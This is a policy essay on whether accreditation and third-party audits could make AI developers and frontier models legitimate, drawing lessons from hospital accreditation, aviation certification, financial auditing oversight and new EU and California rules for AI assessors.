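# Accreditation as a source of legitimacy for AI developers and models: lessons from medicine, aviation and financial auditing

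## What accreditation is and how it confers legitimacy

Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that an organisation which checks other organisations is competent and impartial. Like audits, certificates and licences, it helps people trust things they cannot examine themselves. A patient cannot tell a skilled surgeon from a clumsy one before the operation. Airline passengers cannot inspect the metal in the wing, and few shareholders could reconstruct a bank's balance sheet even with access to its books. The surgeon, the airline and the bank all know more about their work than the people who rely on them, and all have a reason to describe it favourably.

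Medicine, aviation and financial auditing have spent decades building bodies that carry out checks on behalf of outsiders, and other bodies that supervise the checkers. Customers and governments now also want to know whether the most powerful AI models are safe, but they mostly have to rely on what the developers tell them. Accreditation might lead people to trust AI developers, and the older fields offer evidence on both whether it would and whether the developers would deserve that trust.

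### Why sellers need someone to vouch for them

Economists call this gap in knowledge information asymmetry. The standard analysis, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), models a market for used cars whose quality varies from 0 to 2, with every level equally common. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so both sides could gain from every sale. The owner knows *x*, but the buyer knows only the average quality of the cars on offer.

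At a price *p* (up to 2), only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The cars on offer therefore have an average quality of *p*/2. A buyer values the average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, and so won't pay *p* for it. Cutting the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. No cars are sold at any price, although buyers with enough money could have profitably bought all of them if they had known each car's quality.

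Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. To see how a certificate works, suppose an inspector in the used-car example stamps only cars of quality 1 or more. Stamped cars then have an average quality of 1.5, so a buyer would pay up to 2.25 for one. The owner of the best car would accept 2, so every stamped car can sell at any price between 2 and 2.25.

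If the inspector carelessly stamps more than one in five of the cars that ought to fail, the average stamped car is worth less than 2 to a buyer, and the owners of the best cars withdraw again. The arithmetic is simplified, but it shows why somebody has to check the inspector. Bad certificates mislead the people who rely on them and make honest certificates worth less. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, draws the same lesson from real schemes. It warns that a "race to the bottom" among certifiers could create unjustified trust in bad systems and undermine trust in sound certificates.

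Sellers of good products want certificates as much as buyers do. Stahl and Strausz (2017) trace the demand for independent certifiers, such as credit-rating agencies, to sellers who know the quality of their product but cannot credibly convey it. That demand does not settle how far a government should go. Under voluntary certification, an uncertified car can still be sold at a lower price, whereas a compulsory minimum standard takes substandard cars off the market, even for buyers who would have accepted something cheap and mediocre. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that a minimum standard may or may not leave society better off, so information asymmetry alone cannot justify one. Akerlof also worried that institutions that cure the lemons problem tend to be large and can gather power "with ill consequences of their own".

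### The chain of approval

Suppose a company stores medical records for hospitals and wants to show that it guards them well. It starts with a *standard*, the written requirements it will be checked against. The usual one for information security is ISO/IEC 27001, which IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) lists among the familiar management standards. The company hires an outside *assessor* to carry out an *audit*, a systematic check of records, controls or systems against the standard that ends in a written opinion. If the company passes, the assessor issues a *certification*, a formal statement that the company meets the standard. Hospitals in another country may not know the assessor, but they can look for its *accreditation*, which an *accreditor* grants after examining whether the assessor is competent and impartial.

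A *licence* is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A doctor who treats patients without a licence breaks the law, whereas the records company can legally trade without its certificate, though it may lose some customers.

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard from the two main international standards organisations, sets out the official vocabulary for most of this. It defines accreditation narrowly, as a statement about an assessor's fitness to perform *specific* activities. An accreditor that approves a laboratory to test drinking water has expressed no view on the laboratory's blood tests. Under the standard, a statement of conformity is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. An audit also needs requirements defined beforehand, so that the assessor has something to compare the evidence with.

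Hospitals and universities use "accreditation" in a second sense, to mean approval of the institution itself rather than of the body that checks it. When an American hospital calls itself accredited, it usually means that inspectors from a private body such as the Joint Commission visited and approved it. In the ISO vocabulary, that would be certification. The ambiguity matters for AI because accrediting an AI auditor would mean approving its skill at checking others, while accrediting an AI developer would mean approving its own conduct, as with a hospital.

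Independence also has a fairly strict definition. A third party is independent of the provider of whatever is being assessed and has no interest in it as a user. In ISO/IEC 17000, second parties include purchasers and regulators who act to protect consumers. First parties include the provider, its investors and any outside consultant who works under the provider's control. An AI company that hires a consultancy to test a model and directs the work has therefore carried out a first-party assessment, even if the consultancy's name is on the report.

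Accreditors also need someone to vouch for them. Britain has a single national accreditation body, UKAS, which accredits more than 3,000 organisations under more than fifteen standards. UKAS and its counterparts abroad answer partly to one another, because teams from other accreditors examine each one against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. Those that pass recognise one another's approvals across borders. One worldwide organisation has run this system since 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). It replaced two older bodies, one for laboratories and one for other assessors.

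So the accreditors at the top of the technical chain are peers, who can be lenient with each other. Their authority rests mostly on law. An accreditor may also draw authority from contracts or market acceptance, as ISO/IEC 17000 recognises, but a government can give it official status, write accredited certificates into regulations, and take both away. Governments also have a say in the purpose of accreditation. An expert group whose work appears in Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) argued that governments, rather than the committees writing technical standards, should set the social goals behind AI certification.

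### Legitimacy in fact and deserved legitimacy

A certificate conveys information, and it can also change how people regard the organisation that holds it, which sociologists study as legitimacy. Most scholars use Mark Suchman's definition of legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of its society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, including Suchman, 2016) later shortened this to perceived appropriateness. It dropped "desirable" because the word invited confusion with reputation and status. People can, for example, accept a tax office as legitimate without liking it.

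Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three forms, according to why people give their approval.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. Early car makers entered endurance contests, and a buyer who wanted a reliable car could reasonably favour the winner. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing. A hospital that opens its wards to inspectors and publishes what they find may win the approval of people who will never be its patients. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity, when an organisation makes sense to people and they take it for granted. Deephouse and colleagues illustrate it with the 1960s saying that no one ever lost their job by buying IBM. Managers had to explain their choice only if they bought a different computer.

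One event can provide all three. The car contests promoted the winners and also made the automobile itself seem respectable and understandable.

Accreditation confers legitimacy largely because most people do not investigate organisations themselves. People don't have time to assess every company whose food they eat, and a state cannot continually assess every organisation in its territory. Deephouse and colleagues therefore distinguish organisations that someone has recently examined and found "proper" from those that people passively treat as "accepted". People often accept an organisation because an influential body, such as a state agency, examined it some time ago.

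Accreditation works as a cue only if it reaches the people meant to rely on it. RTAU observed that patients turn to doctors and nurses to learn whether a health care product is trustworthy. Some sustainability labels failed because consumers did not recognise them. An AI certificate that only specialists understand might still work through hospital purchasing departments or insurers, but it would do little directly for the public.

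All of this describes *legitimacy in fact*, which means that people believe an organisation's conduct is acceptable. *Deserved legitimacy* means that there are good grounds for that belief. Either can exist without the other. A rigorous label that shoppers ignore deserves trust but does not receive it. Investors trusted the American energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, relying on accounts that the audit firm Arthur Andersen had approved and that turned out to be badly misleading.

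Legitimacy can also widen the gap by itself. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that an organisation which adopts the expected structures protects itself "from having its conduct questioned". This protection is much of why legitimacy is valuable to the organisation, but it is a hazard for everyone else. Deephouse and colleagues add that some prominent organisations may receive only pro forma scrutiny from their regulators. Official approval would then reflect an organisation's existing standing, while outsiders would assume the organisation had earned that standing by passing a real assessment. Certification for show is the extreme case. A survey showing that people trust certified companies would establish legitimacy in fact, but not whether the companies deserve it. That would require evidence about what the assessor examined and whether certified organisations do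 less harm.

### The four fields side by side

The older fields arrange the chain differently, and none follows the ISO pattern exactly. The table shows the main US arrangement for each field and, for AI, the position in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters.

| Field | Object of the check | Assessor | Who checks the assessor | Without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
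| Medicine | A hospital's care and safety procedures | A private accreditor such as the Joint Commission, or state inspectors | The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people | No Medicare payments; most states also require a licence to operate |
| Aviation | The design of an aircraft type, then each aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration, partly through manufacturers' own employees | The agency supervises those employees; Congress and an inspector general oversee the agency | The aircraft may not enter airline service |
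| Financial auditing | A listed company's annual accounts | A private audit firm that the company pays | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), under the securities regulator | The company cannot file valid accounts and may lose its listing |
| AI (frontier models) | A model's dangerous capabilities and the developer's safeguards | The developer, plus outside testers it agrees to admit | No official body yet; California must set criteria for assessors by January 2028 | The developer may still release the model |

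AI differs most from the other fields in the last column. A hospital, a plane maker or a listed company that fails its check loses income or the right to operate. California's new law on AI assessors, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but expressly makes hiring one voluntary for developers. Any pressure to hire one will have to come from customers, insurers or courts. In court, an audit to a recognised standard will count as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

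The companies at issue are *frontier developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by computing power and revenue. The California statute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a *large* frontier developer as a frontier developer with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer a definition based on performance, which covers any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, because capabilities bear more directly on risk than computing power does.

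Outsiders can't easily verify these companies' safety claims, partly because much of the evidence is secret. Some of it should be, since a full account of a model's safeguards would help people break them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework (their rules for assessing and limiting severe risks) and summaries of their risk assessments, but lets them redact trade secrets and security details. Developers also send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and these summaries are exempt from California's public-records law.

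The systems also change quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks when a developer adjusts the model or the software around it. The developer's staff who judge a model's safety may face pressure to approve it in time for a launch. Outside investigators often depend on the developer for the means to investigate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack in which an OpenAI model took part. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and relied on a model from the same family as the one in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

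The market for AI closely resembles the one Akerlof described. A cautious developer pays for precautions, but a careless one can make similar claims at lower cost, and customers who see only the claims have no reason to pay extra for caution. Brundage and colleagues make this argument for auditing, and it is good but incomplete.

The used-car model fails in one respect. It assumes that the seller knows whether the car is a lemon, but frontier developers do not fully understand the systems they build and cannot anticipate all of the risks. An assessor can uncover what a company knows but has not disclosed. When the company does not know either, the assessor has to produce new knowledge about the model, which is harder than checking a balance sheet and needs different skills. There is some evidence that outsiders can do part of this work. Government testers in Britain and the United States,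 testing models before release, have found safety problems that the developers had missed or left in place, and the developers then fixed them.

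## The standard an AI developer is measured against

An auditor of company accounts works from two sets of rules. *Accounting standards* govern how the company draws up its accounts, such as when to count a sale as income and how to value unsold stock. *Auditing standards* govern how the auditor checks them, including how much evidence to gather and what the written opinion must contain. Suppose a company signs a three-year service contract and books all the income on the first day. The accounting standards determine whether the company made a mistake, and the auditing standards determine whether the auditor also made one if they never opened the contract.

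The accounting rules and the auditing rules both took decades to form. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made audited accounts central to investor protection before either set of rules resembled its modern form. A committee of accountants began issuing accounting rules in 1939, another body replaced it in 1959, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the American rules today, took over in 1973. A scandal sped up the development of the auditing rules. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported about $19 million of stock and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the stock, and normal practice did not require them to. Within a year the profession told auditors to attend stock counts and to confirm debts with customers.

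AI developers face calls for audits at a similarly early stage. Several documents now set out what a developer should do, but far less has been written about what an auditor must do before signing an opinion on a frontier model.

### Rules about process and rules about results

A *process standard* prescribes how an organisation should work, while a *result standard* prescribes what its product must achieve. The airworthiness rules for large airliners contain many result standards. The wing must bear 1.5 times the heaviest load expected in service for at least three seconds without failing. The manufacturer must also show that a full cabin can be evacuated within 90 seconds, in the dark, using half the exits. An aircraft that exceeds this limit fails the test, however well the manufacturer documented its design process. When Airbus ran the trial for the A380 in 2006, 873 people got out in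 78 seconds.

Aviation also uses process standards, particularly for software. The usual standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for how a manufacturer plans, writes, reviews and tests flight code, with more objectives where a failure would be more dangerous. Regulators accept a process standard here because nobody can run a program long enough to observe directly that it almost never fails.

That is a reason for some patience with AI standards, which mostly govern process. But a company can follow every step of a process standard and still build something dangerous. In aviation, the process rules for software sit under rules about results for the whole aircraft, and a regulator decides how much danger is too much. No regulator has yet set an equivalent of the 90-second limit for evacuating an aircraft for the severe risks of frontier models.

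### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known certifiable AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It applies to a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation directs its work. The organisation decides which activities the system will cover, adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and has its managers review the findings. An annex lists controls, for example on data, and the organisation selects those it considers relevant and explains why it left out the rest.

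In a comparison of standards, the British standards body BSI (2026) describes the requirements for designing and testing AI systems as "process-level" and the controls as selectable. *Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, the list of AI programmes at ANAB, a leading American accreditor, similarly covers organisations that certify ISO/IEC 42001 management systems and organisations that certify people, but includes no programme for assessors of AI models.

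Consider a frontier developer that received its certificate in March and released a new model in November. A hospital thinking of buying access to the model finds the certificate on the developer's website. The hospital may conclude that:

- at the time of the audit, the developer had an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out and a routine for assessing risks;
- an outside certifier sampled the developer's records and was satisfied that the management system met the standard;
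- if the certifier holds accreditation for this standard, another body has examined its competence to audit management systems;
- the new model should have gone through the developer's own risk assessment, provided that the certificate's scope includes it.

The hospital may not conclude that:

- anyone outside the company has tested the new model, or that the certifier looked at it at all;
- the model's risks fall below a particular level, since the standard sets no such level;
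- the developer applies every control in the annex;
- the developer complies with the European Union's AI Act.

The last mistake is easy to make because the Act also requires some developers to have a management system, though of a different kind. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system in the Act. BSI found nothing in the standard that matches the Act's duties to report serious incidents and communicate with the authorities.

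The hospital can learn more by asking for the certificate's scope and the developer's list of chosen controls. It can also ask whether the certifier read the risk assessment for any model the developer later released. Good answers would make the certificate more informative, but they would still describe only the company's practices. Those practices matter, because a company that doesn't routinely assess risks will probably miss more of them, but the hospital needs evidence about the November model itself to judge it.

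### Voluntary guidance and certificates for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" covers working out where and how people will use a system and whom it might harm, and "measure" covers testing and tracking the risks identified. The framework is voluntary and NIST offers no certificate for following it, so when a developer advertises its "alignment" with the framework, that alignment is self-declared. An outside assessor could check the claim, but would first have to turn the framework's broad recommendations into requirements that a company can fail.

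AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, audits and insurance for AI agents (software that uses a model to carry out tasks). The audit firm Schellman describes AIUC-1 as the first security, safety and reliability standard for AI agents. A law firm, the research organisation MITRE and the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance helped develop it.

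*Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports an early case of certification. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced in May 2026 that these agents had passed an assessment by Schellman. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR Registry, where business customers can look up providers.

An AIUC-1 certificate covers the agent as sold, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards. That suits a customer who wants to buy the agent, but the certificate is much less informative about the underlying model, which another company may have built and which may behave differently in another product.

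In 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) began offering AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2 examinations. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls of a company that handles other people's data or runs services for them. Cloud providers commonly show customers one. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* explains that the examination is "assertion-based", meaning that it starts from a statement by the company's management about its own system.

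SOC 2 has the same double structure as financial auditing. The AICPA publishes criteria for the company's controls and, separately, standards for the accountant who examines them. But SOC 2 alone covers little of how an AI agent behaves. KPMG expects a forthcoming revision of the criteria to include AI. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the joint offering already fills part of the gap by adding technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of service, so the article's praise for the combination carries less weight. The design is still sensible, because it combines rules for the company, rules for the examiner and tests of the product.

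### Europe's harmonised standards

The European Union is trying to connect AI standards to law. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide *high-risk* systems, such as AI for hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. *Harmonised standards* turn those duties into technical specifications. A company that follows a standard formally approved by the European Commission is legally presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

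The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April 2025 that the work would continue into 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter about AI standards, gave two reasons for the delay. The committee is one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, so consensus comes slowly. The Commission had also asked for standards on matters "where there is no existing state of the art". Unlike slow consensus, this second problem cannot be solved by more meetings, because the underlying science is missing.

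In October 2025 the two European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, agreed that an AI draft that did well in its public consultation could skip the usual final vote. The committee would deal with the comments in the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this an "exceptional and temporary measure". It saves months, but it means publishing standards with known criticisms unanswered.

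EU lawmakers adjusted too, amending the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

The first of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management systems, is now in use. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's whole life. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that it became applicable on 14 October, after a formal decision by the Commission. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the other standards on risk management,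 logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development. Germany's public consultation on the risk management draft closed only on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards institute.

That draft shows that Europe is still far from a result standard. According to DIN's summary, it requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two makers of hiring software could set very different limits on wrongful rejections and both comply. The cybersecurity draft comes closer to a result standard because, as DIN describes it, it gives objective criteria for deciding whether a particular safeguard adequately achieves its security goal.

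Who writes these documents is also in some dispute. A complainant questioned the European Commission about the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts on the AI committee. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). How much human oversight is enough is partly a political choice, so some experts want governments to set such goals.

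For frontier developers, the scope of these standards matters more than the delay. They apply to high-risk systems, so they cover a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model but not the model itself. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice, which relies heavily on safety frameworks that developers write themselves.

### When the developer sets its own exam

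Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, a safety framework can set a threshold that requires action when crossed. Frameworks typically name dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. They describe the test results that would count as a warning and the safeguards that must then be in place. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

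The objection to auditing a developer against its own framework is that the developer chose the threshold. One company might promise to withhold any model that measurably helps biology novices produce a dangerous virus, while a rival promises "appropriate" safeguards "where warranted". An auditor might fail the first company for missing one test and pass the rival, although the first is far more careful. The rival's auditor would have almost nothing to compare the evidence with. A company could also relax its framework shortly before a new model would breach it.

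Defenders of audits against such frameworks reply that disclosure laws make the frameworks binding. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Illinois has added a duty to undergo audits. These rules make it hard for a developer to weaken its framework unnoticed, because journalists, rivals and officials can compare the versions. A developer that breaks its commitments can face legal action as well as embarrassment.

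The reply is much weaker on what the developer promises. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds and safeguards, but the developer still decides where the thresholds lie. The law can stop a developer from changing its standard partway through an assessment without making that standard demanding. Penalties for breaking a precise commitment may even encourage a company's lawyers to write a vague one.

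Europe's Code of Practice leaves developers somewhat less room. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment that requires a developer to assign four responsibilities (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance) and describe the allocation in its framework. The developer must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor could mark down a framework that left out one of the four responsibilities, even if the developer disagreed with the requirement. The obligations behind the Code also became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). But these requirements, too, concern process, so a developer could fill all four roles well and still choose a reckless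 threshold.

Aviation handles the same difficulty better. When a new aircraft has a feature that the existing rules do not cover, the Federal Aviation Administration writes *special conditions* for that design. The manufacturer knows the design best and often proposes how to demonstrate that it is safe, but the regulator has to agree. AI developers could likewise keep drafting their frameworks while an outside body approved the thresholds. Without such a body, an auditor could at least give separate opinions on whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough. A developer that passed only on the first question would then find it harder to advertise the result as proof of safety.

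### The missing rules for the audit itself

Even with a good framework, AI auditors would have no equivalent of the rule that financial auditors attend stock counts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of research on *system integration audits*, gives some idea of how unsettled AI auditing is. These audits examine how a model works together with data, other software, users and other AI systems. A model might perform well alone and still cause harm if, for example, a hospital's software feeds it patient records in the wrong format.

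The researchers searched six databases in November 2024 and added documents from their own collection. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of those, 38 only proposed or sketched an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Only 26 used the word "auditor", usually without explaining the person's position or qualifications, and most of the audits had no independent external auditor. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The documents contained more than 28 approaches and covered 33 qualities to be assessed, from accuracy to trust.

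Davis and colleagues compared this literature with three conditions that aviation applies to its integration audits. The auditors are external and independent. They follow a traceable procedure under a standard. They also test at the level where a fault could occur, which can mean testing the whole aircraft. The AI audits generally failed the first two conditions. They readily met the third, but only because the researchers had excluded audits that looked at a model alone.

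The figures describe published research better than they describe the audit market. The review searched mostly academic databases and left out ISO standards, and only 17 of its 58 documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. A researcher who proposes a new method also has no particular reason to hire an independent auditor, so the shortage of independent auditors is less serious than it looks. The lack of common criteria is a bigger concern, because a customer cannot compare two developers that have both passed if each audit measures different qualities in a different way.

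Policymakers have since moved faster to demand audits than to set rules for conducting them. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on leading AI companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether their safeguards work. Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore meet the commitment either through months of adversarial testing or by having a consultant read its policies.

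## Who approves the assessors

The White House accord leaves each AI company to decide who counts as a qualified auditor. In hospital care, medical devices and financial auditing, public bodies make that decision. These bodies examine assessors before the work starts, and some also re-check finished work and remove assessors that do it badly. The re-checking matters because assessors with excellent credentials have repeatedly missed serious problems.

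### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

Until 2002, American audit firms largely policed one another through peer review. Deloitte finished its last review of Arthur Andersen while Enron was collapsing, and gave Andersen a passing report. Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a company listed in the United States. To register, it mostly has to disclose information such as its clients, fees and past disciplinary proceedings. The harder test is inspection after registration, which the PCAOB carries out every year for firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and at least once every three years for most others. Inspectors choose some of the firm's finished audits, usually ones where they expect problems, and read the working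 papers. If an auditor accepted a company's valuation of its unsold stock without testing the figures behind it, and lacked enough evidence for its opinion, the inspectors would record a deficiency even if the valuation later proved correct.

In 2024 inspectors found deficiencies this serious in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, the firms were registered, had experienced staff and detailed auditing standards, and knew that an inspector might read their files.

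The PCAOB can fine a firm, cancel its registration and bar individuals from auditing listed companies. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of staff cheated on internal training tests.

Inspections also depend on surprise. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff in the United States obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, including some lists obtained through a former PCAOB employee whom the firm had hired. The staff reviewed working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. For the same reason, an accreditor that re-checked AI evaluations would have to keep secret which evaluations it had chosen and its own test questions.

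The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is open to political pressure. It is formally a private non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on the SEC's power to remove those members. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and hand its work to the SEC, but the Senate left that provision out of the final law. The PCAOB kept its legal powers, but the SEC pushed out its chair in July 2025 and appointed a new one in January 2026. An AI accreditor inside a government department would have even less protection from such pressure.

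### How Medicare re-inspects hospitals

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, checks private hospital accreditors more directly. When an accreditor applies for approval, CMS compares its standards and inspection methods with the federal health and safety conditions, and can approve it for up to six years. State inspectors then do their own full inspections of a sample of hospitals, normally within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, and CMS counts the serious deficiencies that they found and the accreditor missed.

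In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, analysed 500 of these *validation surveys*, carried out in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals. The Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of the 157 (78%), or about 25% of the whole sample. Under Medicare's rules, a rate of 20% has been grounds for reviewing an accreditor.

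The 78% figure probably overstates the danger to patients. A hospital can change between two visits, and many of the missed deficiencies were problems with the building, such as its fire protection, rather than with medical care. But the comparison is far more informative than an accreditor's description of its own methods, because two sets of inspectors looked at the same hospitals. No one collects equivalent figures for AI assessors.

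CMS could do little about the results at the time. Congress had written the Joint Commission's role into the 1965 Medicare law, so the agency had no power to withdraw its approval. Congress did not end that privilege until 2008. Legislators could repeat the mistake in AI by naming a particular evaluator in a statute because it is the best one available at the time.

### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

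In the European Union, organisations called *notified bodies* assess higher-risk medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. A national authority designates and supervises each notified body, but the certificates the body issues are valid in every member state. Manufacturers can choose a notified body from any EU country, so patients across the EU depend partly on the least demanding national authority.

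Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants under a quality system approved by TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP had declared that it used medical silicone, but it filled many of the implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

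A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered PIP was using the wrong silicone if it had checked the company's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. They had to investigate only when they had evidence that a device might not comply. But an assessor is unlikely to find such evidence if it announces its visits and reads only what the manufacturer shows it.

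The EU changed the rules for notified bodies, which assess manufacturers, and for the national authorities that oversee them. From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined each national authority when it examined a notified body. A 2017 regulation then required every notified body to reapply. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products.

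Stricter approval rules created a shortage of assessors. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers waited a long time for certificates, and the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028. The same could easily happen in AI, where few organisations can test a frontier model. Strict entry rules might leave every developer queuing for the same two or three assessors, and politicians would face pressure to relax the rules or postpone the audits.

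### Accrediting AI certifiers

AI already has one conventional accreditation route. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard. It adds to the general rules for certifiers, for instance on what an audit team must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. To accredit a certifier, a national accreditor such as UKAS or ANAB reads its procedures, checks its staff's qualifications and watches its auditors carry out a real audit. It then repeats its checks periodically after granting accreditation.

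Watching a real audit is a good way to judge competence, but here it shows only whether a certifier can audit management systems. A certifier could fully meet ISO/IEC 42006 without employing anyone who can test whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen.

The British government considered professional certification for the people who assess AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party assessors were a relatively small part of that market. The department saw certification as a promising way to raise quality but judged it too early to start, because the field had not agreed on the skills, ethics and standards that a certificate would attest to. It planned first to bring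 together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework.

That caution was reasonable for a national professional certificate, because an official mark based on vague criteria would have helped weak assessors as much as good ones. It was a less convincing reason to delay approving assessors for frontier models, since governments can approve a handful of organisations for a specific job without first creating a profession.

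### California's designation process and registry

California is setting up two approval systems at once. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026.

SB 813, the law on independent verification organisations, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria for designation. According to the text on GovBuddy, applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

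- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable ways to measure them;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages its conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company it assesses, including in its management and operations.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Each IVO will report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on standards and criteria.

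The 2028 deadline applies to the rules. The law sets no date by which the agency must designate the first IVO.

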